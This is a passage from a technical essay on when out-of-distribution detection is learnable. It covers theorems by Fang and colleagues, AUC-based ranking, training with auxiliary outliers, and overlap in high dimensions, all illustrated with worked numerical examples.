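The alternative to a prior is to rule out some outlier distributions altogether. Fang and colleagues find the condition for learnability when a family has finitely many in-distributions. They consider this case realistic because researchers build detectors on a limited number of datasets. Each P may still be paired with infinitely many Qs, and α is unknown again.

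Their compatibility condition concerns all the Qs that the family pairs with the same P. For every ε > 0, the class must contain one detector that satisfies two requirements:

- its false-alarm rate is within ε of the smallest in the class;
- its miss rate against each of these Qs is within ε of the smallest that the class allows for that Q.

When the input space is bounded, detection is learnable in such a family if and only if this condition holds (Theorem 11). The excess risk can then shrink almost as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of training inputs.

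The condition is sufficient because the learner can use a large enough sample to identify which P on a finite list produced the data. It can then output the detector stored for that P. This detector works for every Q on the list, so the learner never needs to identify Q. The linear condition for a single pair is the special case in which the list has one P and one Q.

When all detectors are available and each Q can be separated from P without error, the condition means that some region contains nearly all of P's probability and almost none of any Q's. Let P be uniform on [0, 1]. If each Q lies entirely outside [0, 1], the interval itself is such a region. Suppose instead that the Qs are the point masses at every input in [0, 1]. Any single Q is still perfectly separable from P, because a detector can reject that one input, which has probability zero under P. But together the point masses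 cover the whole interval, so a region that excludes them all contains none of P's probability.

Mixtures give a quick way to recognize failures like this. Suppose some weighted mixture of the Qs overlaps with P, and again let s be the integral of the smaller of the two densities. As with a single pair, F + M is at least s against the mixture, and so against at least one of the Qs in it. In the example, the uniform mixture of the point masses is P itself, so s = 1 even though each Q alone can be detected perfectly. An outlier family must therefore be separable from P as a whole, not just one member at a time.

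As written, the condition is a little stronger than learnability requires, because it demands one fixed detector for all the Qs. Suppose that P is uniform on [2, 3], that each Q is a point mass somewhere in [0, 1], and that every detector in the class accepts [2, 3] and one point of [0, 1], a different point for each detector. Each detector fails completely against one Q, so the compatibility condition does not hold. But a learner can subtract 2 from its first training input and choose the detector that accepts the resulting point. This point is uniformly random, so for any given Q the learner picks the wrong detector with probability zero, and its expected excess risk is zero. The "only if" half of the theorem therefore needs to allow a random choice among detectors. The difference disappears when each P comes with finitely many Qs, since a learner that does well on average against each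 of them must sometimes output a detector that does well against all of them.

Seleznova and colleagues restrict Q differently. After their impossibility proof, they redefine the task as finding the support of P, so that an input counts as an outlier only if it lies outside the support. This is equivalent to considering only Qs that put all their probability outside the support. They do this because whether an input counts as an outlier would otherwise depend on Q, although Q has no effect on whether the classifier labels that input correctly. A detector that accepts exactly the support has no false alarms and no misses against any of these Qs, so the compatibility condition holds for each P.

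The drawback is that outliers inside the support no longer count. For a Gaussian P, the support is the whole space, so the ideal detector accepts every input, however far from the mean. Learning the support from a sample is also difficult if P can be any distribution, because a region without any training inputs may lie outside the support or may simply not have come up yet.

When α is known, we can limit how dense the outliers are instead of where they fall. Accepting an input is the right decision if α times its density under Q is at most (1 − α) times its density under P. If this holds for every Q in the family and every input that P can produce, then accepting exactly the inputs that P can produce is optimal whichever Q occurs. At α = 0.1, the outliers may be up to nine times as dense as the ordinary inputs, and at α = 0.01, up to 99 times. Such a family can contain many different Qs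 that overlap heavily with P, and a learner that knows P has no excess risk on any of them.

This detector misses every outlier that falls among the inputs P can produce, but it has no excess risk because missing these outliers adds less risk than rejecting the ordinary inputs around them would. The stuck camera lies outside such a family. If its one frame lies in a cell with a thousandth of P's probability, the outliers there are at least a thousand times as dense as the ordinary frames, and at α = 0.1 an operator who knew the cell would reject every frame in it.

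## Ranking inputs instead of accepting or rejecting them

Most detectors in use give each input a score, higher for inputs that look more ordinary. The operator later picks a threshold and rejects inputs that score below it. Researchers usually compare these detectors by AUC, the area under the curve that plots 1 − F against M as the threshold moves.

The AUC of a ranking is also the probability that it places an input drawn from P above one drawn independently from Q, with a tie counting as half. A ranking that puts every ordinary input above every outlier has an AUC of 1, and a ranking that gives all inputs the same score has an AUC of 1/2.

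AUC is defined using one input from each source, so it does not depend on α, the share of outliers in the traffic. Fang and colleagues call detection learnable under AUC if the learner's regret goes to zero at one rate for the whole family of domains as the training sample grows. Regret is the gap between the best AUC in the learner's class of rankings and the AUC the learner reaches, averaged over training samples. Expanding a family to include every possible outlier share never changes whether it is learnable in this sense (part of their Theorem 1).

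### A single pair is always learnable

Under the α-risk, one pair of overlapping distributions was enough for an impossibility result because the best detector changes with α. The best ranking stays the same, because when P and Q are known, α only moves the cutoff on the ratio of their densities. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* (Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, 2008) shows that no other score has a higher ROC curve at any point, so ranking by this ratio also gives the largest AUC.

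A learner that handles only one pair can therefore have a ranking within 1/n of the best written into its code. In the example with P uniform on [0, 1] and Q uniform on [1/2, 3/2], the best ranking puts everything below 1/2 at the top, the shared interval in the middle and everything above 1 at the bottom. It fails to separate a draw from P from a draw from Q only when both land in the shared interval, which happens a quarter of the time, and its AUC is 7/8. Overlap lowers the best possible AUC, but regret is measured against that best value, so a learner that outputs this ranking has zero regret.

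Ranking only postpones the difficulty with α. An operator who wants a small α-risk must still decide how much of the shared interval to accept, and the ranking doesn't help because it gives every input in that interval the same rank.

### A linear condition for two outlier distributions

What remains is the possibility that one P comes with different outliers. Suppose that a family pairs P with both Q₁ and Q₂, and write A(Q) for the best AUC in the class against Q. The linear condition under AUC requires, for every weight w between 0 and 1,

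A(w·Q₁ + (1 − w)·Q₂) = w·A(Q₁) + (1 − w)·A(Q₂).

The linear condition under risk mixed ordinary inputs with outliers. This one holds P fixed and mixes two kinds of outlier.

Learnability requires the condition (Theorem 3 of Fang and colleagues). For any fixed ranking, the AUC against the mixture is the weighted average of its AUCs against Q₁ and Q₂. No single ranking can beat the best one against either, so the left side of the equation is never larger than the right. Now suppose a learner has regret at most ε against both. It trains only on data from P, so its output has the same distribution whether the outliers come from Q₁ or Q₂. Its average AUC against the mixture is therefore at least the right side minus ε, and so the left side is at least that large too. As ε goes to zero, the two sides must be equal. This argument holds even if the family doesn't contain the mixture.

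### Two inputs

The smallest example has two inputs, a and b. P produces each with probability 1/2, and the outliers are either always a or always b. If they are always a, the best ranking puts a below b. Half the time P produces b, which is ranked correctly above the outlier. The other half of the time P produces a, which ties with the outlier and counts as half, so the AUC is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The table covers all three possible rankings.

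| Ranking | AUC if outliers are always a | AUC if outliers are always b | AUC against the even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| a below b | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| b below a | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| a and b tied | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The best ranking scores 3/4 in each case alone, so the linear condition would require a score of 3/4 against the even mixture. That mixture is P itself, and no ranking can separate P from itself, so the condition fails.

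In every row of the table, the first two AUCs sum to 1, so the learner's averages over training samples also sum to 1, and one of them is at most 1/2. The worst-case regret is therefore at least 1/4, however many training inputs the learner has. Ranking a and b equally gives a worst-case regret of exactly 1/4. Knowing P and α perfectly doesn't help, because they don't determine which of the two inputs the outliers will be.

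Fang and colleagues use this example to prove their impossibility theorem over all domains (Theorem 6). If the class contains two rankings that put some pair of inputs in strictly opposite orders, detection is not learnable under AUC over the total space. The theorem also holds under a weaker assumption, for example if the class can only put a below b or tie them. Putting a below b is better by 1/4 against outliers that are always a, and the tie is better by 1/4 against outliers that are always b, so regret of at least 1/8 is unavoidable in one of the two cases. The theorem therefore applies to every class except those in which all rankings order the inputs identically.

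The worst-case regret grows with the number of inputs. If all outliers come from one of the N equally likely cells, ranking that cell at the bottom gives an AUC of 1 − 1/(2N). But the AUCs of any fixed ranking against the N cells average to 1/2, because drawing from a randomly chosen cell is the same as drawing from P. The worst-case regret is therefore at least 1/2 − 1/(2N), which is 1/4 for two cells and 0.4995 for a thousand. If P has no point masses and every ranking is available, no learner can guarantee a lower worst-case regret than giving all inputs the same score.

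### Which overlaps cause the conflict

Lemma 2 of Fang and colleagues describes a more general conflict. Let O₁ be the set of inputs where P overlaps with Q₁, and O₂ the set where P overlaps with Q₂. Suppose that P gives positive probability to the part of O₁ outside O₂ and to the part of O₂ outside O₁. Suppose also that the class contains a best possible ranking against Q₁ and a best possible ranking against Q₂. Then the linear condition fails and detection is unlearnable.

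This follows from the density ratios. Let x be an input in O₁ but not O₂, and y one in O₂ but not O₁. Q₁ never produces y, so the best ranking against Q₁ puts y above x. The best ranking against Q₂ reverses that order, because Q₂ never produces x.

Breaking the condition takes two outlier distributions that overlap P in different places, although Fang and colleagues summarize the lemma by saying that one overlapping domain is enough, under suitable assumptions. Let P be uniform on [0, 1] and let the outliers be uniform on [t, t + 1] for any t ≥ 0. All of these overlap P when t is below 1, but ranking smaller numbers higher is optimal against every one of them. A learner that always outputs this ranking therefore has zero regret on an infinite family, even with α unknown. This changes if the family also includes outliers uniform on [−1/2, 1/2], which overlap the lower half of P, while those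 on [1/2, 3/2] overlap the upper half. The best possible AUC is 7/8 against either one alone but only 3/4 against their even mixture, so no single ranking is optimal against both.

The lemma doesn't catch every conflict. In the two-input example, suppose one kind of outlier is a with probability 0.6 and the other is a with probability 0.4. Both overlap P everywhere, so the lemma doesn't apply, but their best rankings are still opposite. The best possible AUC is 0.55 for each kind alone and 0.5 for the mixture. Even this small gap makes the family unlearnable.

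Under AUC, detection can also be unlearnable without any overlap if the class of rankings is limited. Fang and colleagues prove this (Theorem 7) for what they call separate classes, in which, for every input, some ranking puts that input strictly below all others. There are 2^m − 2 ways to divide m inputs into ordinary inputs and outliers, with at least one of each. A class with a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many patterns of comparisons it can produce, ranks only a polynomial number of these divisions perfectly. So for large m, there is a division on which no ranking in the class reaches an AUC of 1. The class does have a perfect ranking against each single outlier in that division, so the linear condition fails, because it would require a best AUC of 1 against all the outliers together. With a VC dimension of 10, fewer than 1,500 possible inputs are enough for this to happen. A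 richer class removes this obstacle when the number of inputs is finite, but it doesn't remove the conflict between a and b, which arises even when every possible ranking is available.

### Networks and point-mass outliers

Fang and colleagues give a version of the result for neural networks that uses outliers concentrated on single inputs (Theorem 19). It applies to networks that output a ranking directly and to the softmax, temperature-scaled and energy scores, provided that the class of rankings is separate. Detection is not learnable under AUC if P is discrete and can produce both a and b, and the family pairs P with one outlier distribution that always produces a and another that always produces b.

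The requirement on the class is easy to meet. On bounded inputs, it is enough that some hidden layer is at least twice as wide as the input and that no earlier layer is narrower than the one before it. Two units per coordinate can measure how far an input lies above and below a chosen point. The sum of these distances is zero only at that point, so the network can rank that point below all others.

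How much this matters depends on how often P produces the two inputs. If each has probability u, ordering them wrongly raises the risk by u, and the worst-case regret from this pair of cases is u/2. For u = 1/2 that is the 1/4 from the table. If P is uniform on a thousand inputs, it is 0.0005, which is negligible. The regret becomes large only when the family allows many of the point masses, and with all thousand it is 0.4995. The theorem's conclusion is the same whether the regret is small or large.

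### Why the AUC results are weaker

Under risk, a single overlapping domain of any kind makes detection unlearnable for these networks when there is one known class. Under AUC, Theorem 19 needs two domains of a special form, and Fang and colleagues describe it as a corresponding but weaker result. They explain that the linear condition under AUC is a weaker necessary condition, further from sufficient than the one under risk. The AUC condition compares outlier distributions only with each other, so it holds automatically if every P in a family comes with just one Q.

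A better proof can't close the whole gap, because learnability under AUC doesn't require a perfect ranking. Fang and colleagues study families in which the even mixture of P and Q has a density between fixed bounds. Under risk, with one known class and an attainable minimum, they show that learnability for these networks is equivalent to the linear condition and to realizability (Theorem 16). Under AUC, they show only that a perfect ranking for every pair implies learnability, which in turn implies the linear condition (Theorem 17). They hope that a stronger necessary condition will restore the equivalence, but the two intervals on their own form such a family, and it is learnable with a best AUC of 7/8 and no perfect ranking.

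The linear condition also does not imply learnability. Let P be nearly uniform on [0, 1], with the interval divided into pairs of narrow strips and one strip in each pair slightly denser than the other. Let Q be uniform on the left half of the interval if the number of pairs with the denser strip on the left is even, and on the right half if it is odd. Each P has only one Q, so the condition holds. A sample that misses even one pair of strips gives no information about the parity, so if the number of strips in the family is unlimited, the worst-case regret stays near 1/4 at every sample size.

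The other gap concerns families with finitely many in-distributions. For these, Fang and colleagues give an exact criterion under risk, the compatibility condition, but none under AUC, and they suggest that a new condition may be needed. The compatibility condition seems to carry over if we state it for rankings and let the learner randomize. It then requires that, for every P and every ε, there is a single way of choosing a ranking, possibly at random, whose average AUC is within ε of the best against each Q that the family pairs with P. A successful learner chooses a ranking in this way when given samples from P, so the condition is necessary. It is sufficient for the same reason as under risk.

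### What a benchmark AUC supports

A benchmark AUC is an estimate for one score and one pair of distributions, but a high value shows that this pair overlaps little. Let s again be the integral of the smaller of the two densities. Since F + M is at least s, the miss rate M is at least s − F whenever F is below s. The area above the ROC curve is therefore at least s²/2, so the AUC is at most 1 − s²/2. Ignoring sampling error, an AUC of 0.99 means that s is at most 0.14, and an AUC of 0.999 means that s is at most 0.045.

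A low AUC doesn't show that outliers are hard to separate from the training distribution, because the score may be poor. For example, the density score for the Gaussian in the plane has an AUC of exactly 1/2 against the diagonal outliers, but a different score would rank them perfectly.

A high AUC on one set of outliers does not guarantee a high AUC on another. The ranking with a below b scores fairly well on a benchmark where the outliers are a, but worse than chance when they are b. High benchmark scores are therefore compatible with the impossibility theorems, because each benchmark fixes its outliers in advance.

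AUC also doesn't determine how many outliers a detector accepts at the threshold in use. Suppose every outlier scores just above the lowest 5% of ordinary inputs. The AUC is 0.95, and a detector set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs misses every outlier. If instead 5% of the outliers score above all ordinary inputs and the rest score below them, the AUC is still 0.95, but the same setting misses only 5% of the outliers. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) objects to evaluating detectors with so little regard for the threshold, and proposes a measure that penalizes scores which leave the two groups close together. AUC doesn't reflect how close the groups are, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

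α matters again once someone has to act on the alarms. With a false-alarm rate and a miss rate of 5% each and one outlier per hundred inputs, about five of every six alarms are false. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image analysis, contains a simulation with rare positives in which the AUC is 0.95 but the average precision, a summary of how many flagged cases are real, is 0.32. Average precision isn't always the better measure, though. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the common advice to prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, whenever positives are rare. It shows that using this area can unduly favor improvements in subgroups where positives are more common. An operator who knows roughly how rare outliers are can compute the expected number of false alarms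 directly from F and α, without either summary.

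## Training with samples of outliers

So far the learner has trained only on ordinary data. Engineers can often also collect inputs that plainly don't belong, such as random web pictures for a network that classifies animals, and train the network to be unsure about them. Researchers call this outlier exposure, and Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, count it among the most powerful approaches. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a standard network set to accept 95% of ordinary images missed 50% of outliers on average. Outlier exposure reduced that average to 4.7%.

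A gain of that size does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because outlier samples address only one obstacle, the learner's ignorance of Q, and only as far as they resemble the outliers that arrive later. They do not remove Bayes error or reveal the outlier share α.

### What the training produces

Let Q′ be the distribution of the auxiliary outliers, the samples that the network trains on, while Q remains the distribution of the test outliers. Wang and colleagues describe the training objective as the usual classification loss on labelled data from P plus λ times a penalty on the auxiliary outliers. The penalty is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the known classes. (They write the weight λ as α, but it is unrelated to the outlier share.) After training, the detector accepts an input if the largest class probability exceeds a threshold.

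We can work out what a perfectly flexible network would learn. Take an input with density p under P and q′ under Q′, and suppose that its label is certain whenever it comes from P. With K known classes, the objective is smallest when the largest class probability equals

1/K + (1 − 1/K) · p/(p + λq′).

The largest class probability rises with the ratio p/q′ for any λ, so the network gives the best possible ranking of inputs against Q′. The operator can account for α afterwards by choosing the threshold. With λ = 1, accepting inputs whose largest class probability is at least 1/K + (1 − 1/K)·α minimizes the α-risk. For ten classes and α = 0.1, that threshold is 0.19.

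The formula changes for ordinary inputs with unclear labels. If an input is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, the network gives each a probability of at most 1/2, even where there are no outliers. With only two known classes, such an input gets the same score as one that is certain to be an outlier. An extra output for outliers avoids this confusion because its ideal value, λq′/(p + λq′), doesn't depend on the labels. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which compares detectors for plant diseases, includes such a network, with a sixth output alongside its five disease classes.

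### When the auxiliary outliers are the right ones

Suppose Q′ = Q and the learner knows α. It then has labelled samples from both sources, so detection becomes standard binary classification. The learner can measure the false-alarm rate of each detector in its class on the ordinary samples and its miss rate on the outliers, then choose the detector with the smallest measured α-risk.

If the measured false-alarm rates all differ from the true ones by at most a, and the measured miss rates by at most b, the excess risk of this choice is at most 2[(1 − α)a + αb]. With α = 0.1, a = 0.005 and b = 0.05, that is 0.019. When the class has a finite VC dimension d, a shrinks like √(d/n) and b like √(d/m), where n and m are the numbers of ordinary inputs and outliers. These rates hold for every P and Q, including overlapping pairs, so one sample size suffices for all of them and detection is uniformly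 learnable at that α.

In the example with 1,000 cells, no learner trained only on ordinary data could guarantee an excess risk below 0.0991 at α = 0.1. A single outlier sample reveals the bad cell, and rejecting only that cell brings the excess risk to zero.

No single sample size is enough for every pair of distributions P and Q when the class has unlimited complexity, just as in ordinary classification. Each pair can still be learned with enough samples. If inputs consist of a fixed number of real-valued features, suitable nearest-neighbour rules approach the Bayes error for every P and Q, at a rate that depends on the pair. Garov and Chaudhuri call this weaker standard non-uniform learnability.

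None of this reduces the Bayes error, even with unlimited samples from both sources.

The outlier samples don't reveal α either, because the engineer decides how many to collect. A learner that has to choose one detector for every α therefore still can't push its worst-case excess risk below the equal-error rate. An unlabelled batch of test inputs gives only a lower bound on α on its own, but a learner that also has samples from Q can estimate α.

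An engineer may not have samples from the right distribution. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* describes the network with the sixth output as "an upper bound of sorts" and calls its assumption operationally demanding. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a factory that wants to detect defects from the sound of its machines. Recordings of healthy machines are plentiful, but defects are rare, and the few that have been recorded may not resemble the next one.

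### When the test outliers are different

The harm from a mismatch depends on how far apart Q and Q′ are. One measure is the total variation distance T, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. T is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same inputs.

A detector's false-alarm rate doesn't depend on the outliers, and its miss rate changes by at most T when Q replaces Q′. Its α-risk therefore changes by at most αT. Now compare the trained detector with the best detector against Q, and suppose that the trained one has an excess risk of e against Q′:

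- Going from Q to Q′ changes the trained detector's risk by at most αT.
- Against Q′, the trained detector's risk is at most e above that of the other detector.
- Going back from Q′ to Q changes the other detector's risk by at most αT.

The excess risk against Q is therefore at most e + 2αT.

The factor 2 is necessary in general. Let P and Q′ both be uniform on [0, 1], with α = 1/2. Every detector has a risk of at least 1/2 against Q′, so a detector that rejects [0, 1] and accepts everything else is optimal. If the test outliers come from [2, 3] instead, this detector errs on every input, while another detector makes no errors. Its excess risk is 1, which equals 2αT.

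The detector that accepts everything has a risk of α, so its excess risk is at most α without any training. The bound improves on this only if T is below 1/2, and an engineer can't check that without samples from Q, which are unavailable.

Even perfect training can produce a detector that does worse than accepting or rejecting every input. Suppose a fraction α = 0.6 of inputs are outliers, P is uniform on [0, 1], and the auxiliary outlier distribution Q′ is uniform on [1/2, 3/2]. Outliers are more common than ordinary inputs on [1/2, 1], where the distributions overlap, so the best detector against Q′ accepts [0, 1/2] and rejects everything else. Its risk against Q′ is 0.2. If the test outliers are instead uniform on [0, 1/2], this detector accepts every outlier and still rejects half of the ordinary inputs, so its risk is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8. Rejecting everything would give a risk of 0.4,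 accepting everything would give 0.6, and accepting only [1/2, 1] would give 0.2.

A partial mismatch can be harmless. In the table, a share w of the test outliers comes from [0, 1/2] and the rest from the auxiliary distribution, so T = w.

| w | Risk of the trained detector | Smallest possible risk | Excess | Bound 2αT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.30 |
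| 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 3/4 | 0.65 | 0.275 | 0.375 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

No other detector does better than the trained one until more than a third of the outliers are of the new kind. The trained detector's risk doubles as that share rises from zero to a third, but the increase is Bayes error, which even a learner that knew Q perfectly couldn't avoid.

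### Outliers that are too far away or in the wrong direction

*RODEO* (2025) analyses a mismatch between auxiliary and test outliers in which the distributions overlap everywhere. Ordinary inputs, test outliers and auxiliary outliers follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread but different centres, and ordinary inputs and outliers are equally common. The best detector against the auxiliary outliers places its boundary halfway between their centre and that of the ordinary inputs. *RODEO* shows that when an adversary may shift each input slightly, this detector's error on the test outliers grows as the auxiliary centre moves farther from the centre of the ordinary inputs.

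The effect can occur without an adversary. In this example, the standard deviation is 1 and the test outliers' centre is 2 away from the ordinary centre. The table gives the detector's error rates after training on various auxiliary outliers.

| Centre of the auxiliary outliers | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Risk at α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the test outliers | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
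| Same direction, distance 4 | 0.023 | 0.500 | 0.261 |
| Same direction, distance 6 | 0.001 | 0.841 | 0.421 |
| Distance 2, direction off by 60° | 0.159 | 0.500 | 0.329 |
| Distance 2, direction off by 90° | 0.159 | 0.841 | 0.500 |

Distant auxiliary outliers are easy to separate from the ordinary data, so the detector's boundary can lie far from that data, with nearer outliers inside it. If the test outliers differ from the ordinary data only in a direction perpendicular to that of the auxiliary outliers, the detector doesn't measure that difference and does no better than chance. *RODEO* concludes that auxiliary outliers should be diverse and close to the ordinary data.

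Results on images also vary with the test outliers. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks trained on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, at the 95% setting. With outlier exposure, the network missed 0.2% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of downsized photographs, and 61% of those from CIFAR-10. A method called VOS, which generates its own outliers, missed 52% and 59%. Compared with VOS, the auxiliary images helped greatly on Tiny ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. We can't tell from these results whether CIFAR-10 is hard because it differs from the auxiliary images or because it resembles CIFAR-100 too closely.

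An evaluation can also overstate how well outlier exposure works if the auxiliary and test outliers come from the same source. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that the usual formulation permits this, and its benchmark protocol draws the two sets of outliers from separate groups. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that if the auxiliary images come from another dataset, a network may learn to recognize that dataset's style or image quality instead of the unfamiliar content.

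*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) finds that outlier exposure improves detection on most benchmarks with new kinds of objects, but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that look very different from natural photographs. Exposure also lowered the network's accuracy by over 10% on images of known classes under changed conditions. The training makes the network unsure across a wide range of inputs, including some it would otherwise have labelled correctly.

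### Measuring how far the outliers move

Total variation does not depend on how similar two inputs are. If all the auxiliary pictures have even brightness values and the test outliers are the same pictures one brightness level higher, T is 1, although we would expect a detector trained on one set to work on the other.

Wang and colleagues instead use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn Q′ into Q. They assume that the penalty on outliers changes at a rate of at most L as the input changes. The trained network's total loss on ordinary inputs and real outliers is then at most the smallest total loss achievable with auxiliary outliers in place of real ones, plus λL times the Wasserstein distance, plus terms that vanish as the two training samples grow.

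This bounds the training loss, but it carries over poorly to accept/reject decisions. A detector with a sharp threshold changes its decision abruptly, so any smooth loss that approximates it closely has a very large L. In the example with the risk of 0.8, the Wasserstein distance between the two outlier distributions is 3/4. A loss that goes from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.1 has L = 10, and with a weight of 0.6 the mismatch term is 4.5, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

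Wang and colleagues define outliers by their labels, which lie outside the known classes. They neither exclude nor discuss overlap, where P and Q can produce the same inputs. Overlap raises the smallest achievable loss, so the theorem remains true but guarantees less.

Distributional-augmented learning deals with mismatch by training the network against the worst outlier distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the auxiliary one. If this distance is large enough to include Q, the mismatch term disappears, but a larger distance also raises the smallest loss that any network can reach.

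In the example, the radius must be 3/4 to include the test outliers, but P is only 1/2 away from the auxiliary distribution. The detector must therefore also handle outliers distributed exactly like P, the most severe form of overlap, and no detector has a risk below 0.4 against them. Rejecting everything has a risk of 0.4 against every outlier distribution, so it minimizes the worst-case risk. This halves the risk of 0.8, but a detector chosen with knowledge of Q would have a risk of 0.2 and would also accept half of the ordinary inputs.

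The measurements are mixed. Wang and colleagues report that on CIFAR-100, their method lowers the average miss rate over five sets of test outliers from 43% with plain outlier exposure to 30%. When Wan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100, it missed fewer photographed house numbers than plain exposure (12% against 52%) but more MNIST digits (65% against 53%). On CIFAR-10 it missed 55% of the MNIST digits, more than twice as many as plain exposure did.

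### Theories that leave overlap out

Wan and colleagues argue that outlier exposure falls short because uniform labels push the network's scores for the different classes too close together, so the scores no longer reflect which known class an outlier resembles. A school bus, for example, looks more like a truck than like a cat. They derive an upper bound on the gap between the average score of ordinary inputs and that of outliers, and conclude that moderate flattening of the scores widens the gap while too much narrows it. Their method replaces the uniform label with a softened version of the network's own prediction. On CIFAR-100, it lowers the miss rate by 9 percentage points against outliers that look very different from the ordinary images, and by 0.6 points against similar ones.

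The theorems don't address overlap. They also don't cover a mismatch between training and test outliers, because the same symbol stands for both. An upper bound on the average gap doesn't guarantee that a gap exists. If the known classes are clear, uniform labels already give the perfectly flexible network described earlier the best ranking against Q′. In that case, the gain from softened labels must come from the limits of real networks and their training, or from test outliers unlike the auxiliary ones.

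*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) proves that an upper bound on the detector's error does not increase when the auxiliary outliers are replaced by a broader collection that contains them. The proof assumes that a detector which does well on the broader collection also does well on the narrower one. That is reasonable when some detector can handle the whole broader collection, but overlap can make such a detector impossible. Take α = 0.6 again, with P uniform on [0, 1] and the original outliers uniform on [1/2, 3/2]. If outliers from [0, 1/2] are added until they make up half of the auxiliary set, the best detector against this mixture accepts only [1/2, 1]. When the test outliers come from the original source, its risk is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the detector trained on the narrower collection.

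Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer*, consider only pairs P and Q that don't overlap. They study transformers, the network architecture behind most current language models, on the family of all such pairs. If the loss for rejecting an ordinary input is at least as large as the loss for giving it a wrong label, transformers can learn detection on this family exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite.

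With one known class and a finite number of possible inputs, a learner can accept the inputs that appeared in training and reject all others. It never misses an outlier, because Q can't produce an input that P produces. Its false-alarm rate is the probability that P produces an input it hasn't seen, which averages at most k/(2.7n) for k possible inputs and n training inputs. But a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels can take about 10^7398 values, so this guarantee requires far more training data than anyone could collect.

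Zhou and colleagues also estimate how the chance of learnability grows with the size of the network. Their lower bound is a number slightly below 1, raised to the power (K + 1)^(k + 1), where K is the number of known classes and k is the number of possible inputs. With two classes and ten possible inputs, the exponent is 177,147, so the bound is useful only if the network's approximation error is tiny.

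These theorems, like those for simpler networks, assume training on ordinary data alone. Zhou and colleagues introduce auxiliary outliers only afterwards, when they explain why real transformers do worse than the theory suggests. They point out that real distributions may overlap, which no algorithm can fix, and that the usual classification loss doesn't penalize a network for accepting outliers. They add such a penalty and generate artificial outliers by moving points at the edge of the training data outward.

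Artificial outliers of this kind contain no new information about Q. The algorithm computes them from ordinary data, so they reflect the designer's guess about where outliers will fall, just as a prior over outlier distributions does. The lower bound of min(α, 1 − α) on the worst-case excess risk therefore applies here too. A good guess can still help, and on CIFAR-100 their method missed fewer than 1% of texture images, though it missed 49% of CIFAR-10 images.

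### Do outlier samples refute the impossibility theorems?

Detection is provably unlearnable when outliers may overlap the training distribution, yet training with a few hundred thousand random images as sample outliers cuts the miss rate on some benchmarks by a factor of ten. According to Wang and colleagues, this training, called outlier exposure, relaxes the strong conditions that detection otherwise needs.

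The proofs that consider many outlier distributions require the training data to have the same distribution whichever outlier distribution Q occurs. This is false when the training data include samples from Q, so the theorems don't apply to a learner that has such samples. Results for such a learner don't contradict the theorems, which concern learners without any information about Q.

If Q can vary independently of Q′, training on samples from Q′ still leaves out-of-distribution detection impossible to learn. The lower bound of min(α, 1 − α) again holds for any P without point masses, no matter how many auxiliary outliers the learner has trained on. But if every Q in the family lies within total variation distance T of Q′, the learner's excess risk is at most 2αT once the samples are large enough.

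Collecting auxiliary outliers broad enough to cover everything does not solve the problem. Let P be uniform on [0, 1] and let the auxiliary outlier distribution Q′ be uniform on [0, 3]. For any α below 3/4, the best detector against Q′ accepts [0, 1] and rejects the rest, so it catches every outlier above 1 but misses every outlier within [0, 1]. When α is at most 1/2, its worst-case excess risk over all Q is α, the same as for a detector that accepts everything, and no learner can guarantee less. Training on broad outliers is still clearly better than accepting everything, because it removes all the errors outside the range of the ordinary data.

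## High-dimensional inputs: shared support with almost no error

When outliers fall inside the range of the ordinary data, the harm to detection depends on how much probability mass P and Q share there. P and Q can each produce every possible input and still be almost perfectly separable when inputs have thousands of coordinates.

### Small differences add up

Let P be the Gaussian in d dimensions whose coordinates are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let Q be P shifted by 0.1 in every coordinate. Both densities are positive everywhere, so P and Q overlap for every d, and detection is unlearnable when α is unknown.

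For α = 1/2, the best detector averages the coordinates of an input and rejects it if the average exceeds 0.05, the midpoint between the average's two centres. These centres are 0.1 apart for every d, but the average has a standard deviation of 1/√d. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 coordinates, the standard deviation is 0.018, so the midpoint lies 2.8 standard deviations from either centre. The Bayes error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 0.05√d. It is 0.48 for one coordinate, 0.31 for a hundred and 0.003 for 3,072.

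This detector's false-alarm rate and miss rate are equal, so its error is also the pair's equal-error rate. A detector built for this pair therefore stays within 0.003 of the best possible risk at every outlier share. The pair is as unlearnable with 3,072 coordinates as with one, but the unavoidable loss is about 170 times smaller. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that loss is below 10^-83.

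The error falls only because each coordinate adds new evidence. The table gives the Bayes error at α = 1/2 for this pair and for two variants.

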